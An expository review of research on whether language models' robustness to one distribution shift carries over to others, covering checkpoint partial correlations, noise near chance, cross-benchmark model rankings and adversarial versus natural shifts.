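At each checkpoint $t$, let $s_t^{\mathrm{ID}}$ be the ID accuracy and $s_t^{d}$ the accuracy on shifted dataset $d$. Boglioni and colleagues fit a curve $f^d$ that predicts the second from the first, then take the residual, which is the part the curve doesn't predict:

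$$e_t^d = s_t^d - f^d(s_t^{\mathrm{ID}})$$

A positive residual means that the checkpoint does better on $d$ than its ID accuracy suggests. The partial correlation between two shifted datasets is the ordinary correlation between their residuals:

$$\rho^{d_1,d_2} = \mathrm{corr}(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2})$$

Here is an example with five invented checkpoints and straight lines for the predictions. All the accuracies are percentages.

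| Checkpoint | ID | Set A | Predicted | Residual | Set B | Predicted | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 56 | 54 | +2 | 49 | 52 | −3 |
| 2 | 65 | 57 | 58 | −1 | 60 | 57 | +3 |
| 3 | 70 | 60 | 62 | −2 | 64 | 62 | +2 |
| 4 | 75 | 65 | 66 | −1 | 66 | 67 | −1 |
| 5 | 80 | 72 | 70 | +2 | 71 | 72 | −1 |

Accuracy on sets A and B rises throughout training, and the ordinary correlation between them is 0.85. The partial correlation, controlling for in-distribution (ID) accuracy, is −0.76, so a checkpoint that does better on set A than its ID accuracy predicts tends to do worse than predicted on set B.

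With so few checkpoints, that result could easily be due to chance. Two unrelated sets of residuals would give a correlation at least this far from zero about a quarter of the time.

#### No stable pattern

Boglioni and colleagues found strong positive partial correlations for some pairs of shifted datasets and negative ones for others. The sign for a given pair could change from one model to another. Larger models did not have stronger partial correlations, and training on MNLI instead of SNLI made little difference. The researchers concluded that any claim about how well a model generalises needs several shifted test sets.

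That advice is sound, but robustness to one of these datasets may still be related to robustness to the others. If many of the scores were almost entirely noise, we would also expect partial correlations that are near zero or keep changing sign.

### How much of the result is noise

OPT barely learned anything that helped on three of the seven shifted datasets. After training on 128 SNLI examples, its four sizes scored between 48.6% and 50.6% on PAWS, 49.9% and 52.2% on WNLI, and 50.6% and 53.0% on ANLI. On a test of 1,000 questions, guessing typically gives a score within about 1.6 points of 50%, so these scores contain hardly any real variation to correlate. Of the 21 possible pairs of datasets, 15 include at least one of these three.

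With less training data, some models had hardly learned the task. OLMo2 13B scored 54.0% on MNLI itself after training on 32 MNLI examples.

Near-chance scores can also be correlated because of changes in how often a model answers "Yes" rather than "No". A model that starts answering "Yes" more often will gain on a test set with many entailments and lose on one with few. That could produce positive and negative partial correlations without any change in the model's ability to recognise entailment.

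Noise near chance can't explain everything, because OLMo2 32B scored above 60% on every test set after training on 128 SNLI examples, and the OLMo2 correlations showed no clear pattern either. But when the same model was trained on MNLI, its accuracy on SNLI averaged 81.8% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 24.8 points, so at least one run probably failed to learn much. Boglioni and colleagues pooled the three runs when they calculated the correlations, so one bad run could have a large effect on them.

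The table of the largest models has better evidence that gains don't transfer. OPT 30B and OLMo2 32B had accuracies within two points of each other on SNLI, but OPT was 16 points better on SciTail, while OLMo2 was 20 points better on PAWS and 22 points better on WNLI. The standard deviations over the three runs were below 6 points on all these datasets. Choosing between the two models by SciTail alone would therefore favour OPT, even though its accuracy on PAWS was around chance. This is only one pair of models, though, and the researchers could not establish whether either had seen any of the test sets in pretraining.

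#### Checkpoints are not different models

Following one model through training has the advantage of keeping its size and pretraining data fixed, but the results are useful for deciding when to stop training. A developer choosing between two models or training methods needs to know whether differences between models on one shifted dataset carry over to others. Those differences may behave quite differently from changes within a single model's training.

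The pattern within a run can depend on which parts of the network a developer trains. Teney and colleagues trained a small BERT model to recognise toxic comments and measured its accuracy on the group of comments it handled worst. Ordinary accuracy and worst-group accuracy usually peaked at different points when they fine-tuned the whole network, but when they trained only the last layer, the best checkpoint by one measure was nearly the best by the other.

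Boglioni and colleagues also studied only one task, and say that other tasks lack suitable shifted test sets. BOSS has three shifted test sets for each of five tasks, although that gives only three pairs to compare per task.

### Rankings of different models

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, did compare different models. They studied compositional generalisation, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. In SCAN, one of their four datasets, a model must turn the command "turn left after jump twice" into two jumps and a left turn. Most of the other tasks involve translating sentences into database queries or logical formulas. (Boglioni and colleagues describe this study as one of language inference, which is a mistake.)

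The researchers divided the datasets into training and test examples in 18 ways, for instance with short sentences for training and long ones for testing. They then retrained six kinds of model on each division and ranked them. If two divisions measure the same ability, the models should rank similarly on both.

Model rankings mostly did not match between divisions. Kendall's tau averaged 0.22 over the 153 pairs of divisions, and only ten pairs reached 0.7. An average of 0.22 means that about 61% of pairs of models were in the same order on both divisions, compared with 50% by chance. Repeating the same test with new random seeds gave an average of 0.76, so unstable training explains only part of the disagreement.

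Sun and colleagues found little agreement even between datasets that test the same kind of generalisation. Agreement averaged 0.16 between datasets that test generalisation from short examples to long ones. Agreement was much higher between datasets written by people (0.54) than between those generated by rules (0.22).

Some of this disagreement is also noise. On one SCAN division, five of the six kinds of model scored 0.4% or less and the sixth scored 95%, so the order of the bottom five is meaningless. Sun and colleagues checked for this problem by correlating the average score on each pair of divisions with the pair's agreement, and found almost no relationship (0.026). But agreement could be low both when nearly every model fails and when nearly every model succeeds, and a linear correlation would miss this.

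Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) found the opposite in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*. They trained 20 kinds of question-answering model on each of several benchmarks and tested them on held-out examples from the same benchmark. The models ranked very similarly on six benchmarks written by people, with tau from 0.69 to 0.94.

These models ranged from early networks of 2016 to much stronger pretrained ones of 2020, which makes similar rankings across benchmarks more likely. All the tests were also in-distribution, so the study shows that a better design usually stays better when retrained on new data, but it doesn't show that a model trained on one benchmark will do well on another. Liu and colleagues point out that models trained only on SQuAD do badly on other datasets.

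They also found the effect of adversarial filtering again in ReCoRD, which excludes every question that an existing model could answer. Results on ReCoRD agreed well with results on SQuAD for models stronger than that one, but poorly for weaker models.

### Adversarial and natural shifts

Language models face deliberate attacks as well as unfamiliar text. For example, an attacker might write "th3 3motion of th1s s3nt3nc3" to confuse a classifier. In image models, robustness to attacks rarely carried over to new photographs. Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, examined whether language models' robustness to attacks carries over to unfamiliar text.

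They tested two sizes of Llama 2 and a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, all of which are now old. PromptRobust and AdvGLUE++ supplied the attacks, while Flipkart's product reviews and DDXPlus's medical cases supplied the natural shifts. They tried two methods that clean up the input before the model answers:

- AHP, designed for attacks, has the model look for suspicious words, remove them and check its own answer.
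- In-context rewriting, designed for natural shifts, has a model rewrite the text in the style of some examples. It comes from *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024), which tested it partly on the sentiment and toxicity datasets in BOSS.

The table shows how many points each method added to or took off the model's accuracy.

| Model and method | PromptRobust | AdvGLUE++ | Flipkart | DDXPlus |
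| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B, AHP | −9.2 | +1.2 | +6.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, AHP | −19.1 | −7.2 | +4.8 | −1.5 |
| Mixtral, AHP | +5.3 | −1.2 | +4.0 | +6.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, rewriting | −0.4 | +7.6 | −4.0 | unclear |
| Llama 2 13B, rewriting | +3.5 | −1.2 | −0.5 | −5.0 |
| Mixtral, rewriting | −11.0 | +5.8 | +4.3 | +4.0 |

The unclear entry is a reported rise in accuracy from 14% to 60%. The 60% is probably a misprint for 16%, because the model's recall on the same test was 16%, and accuracy and recall match in nearly every other result on the two natural shifts.

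Yang, Tab and colleagues report that the relationship between robustness to attacks and robustness to natural shifts is neutral for the smaller Llama, negative for the larger Llama and positive for Mixtral. They have little evidence for these labels. For each benchmark, they rescaled the three or four available scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1, plotted the attack scores against the natural-shift scores, and used the slope of the fitted line as the "correlation". The rescaling makes a 4-point range on Flipkart count as much as a 23-point range on DDXPlus. Flipkart contributed only 300 reviews and DDXPlus only 100 cases, so many of the changes in the table could be due to chance. The researchers say that a single bad result, AHP on PromptRobust, strongly influenced the negative relationship for the larger Llama.

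The individual results are more useful than the slopes. Rewriting lowered Mixtral's score by 11 points on one set of attacks and raised it by 6 on the other, even though the two benchmarks share some kinds of attack. If gains don't transfer between two tests of adversarial robustness, a single number can't adequately describe how adversarial robustness relates to natural shifts.

### Stronger models

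Some of the difficulties with OPT and OLMo2 should be smaller for stronger models, which are less likely to score near chance. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested a milder shift by rewording benchmark questions without changing their meaning. Scores fell significantly, but the models' ranking stayed much the same. As with SQuAD, the stable ranking may reflect only general ability.

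Among the 2026 models tested on Humanity's First Exam, failing one version of a question only weakly predicted failing a close variant. These failures are too few and too specific to individual versions for a calculation like Boglioni and colleagues'. That calculation requires shifted test sets that are hard enough to show differences between models but easy enough that the models aren't guessing.
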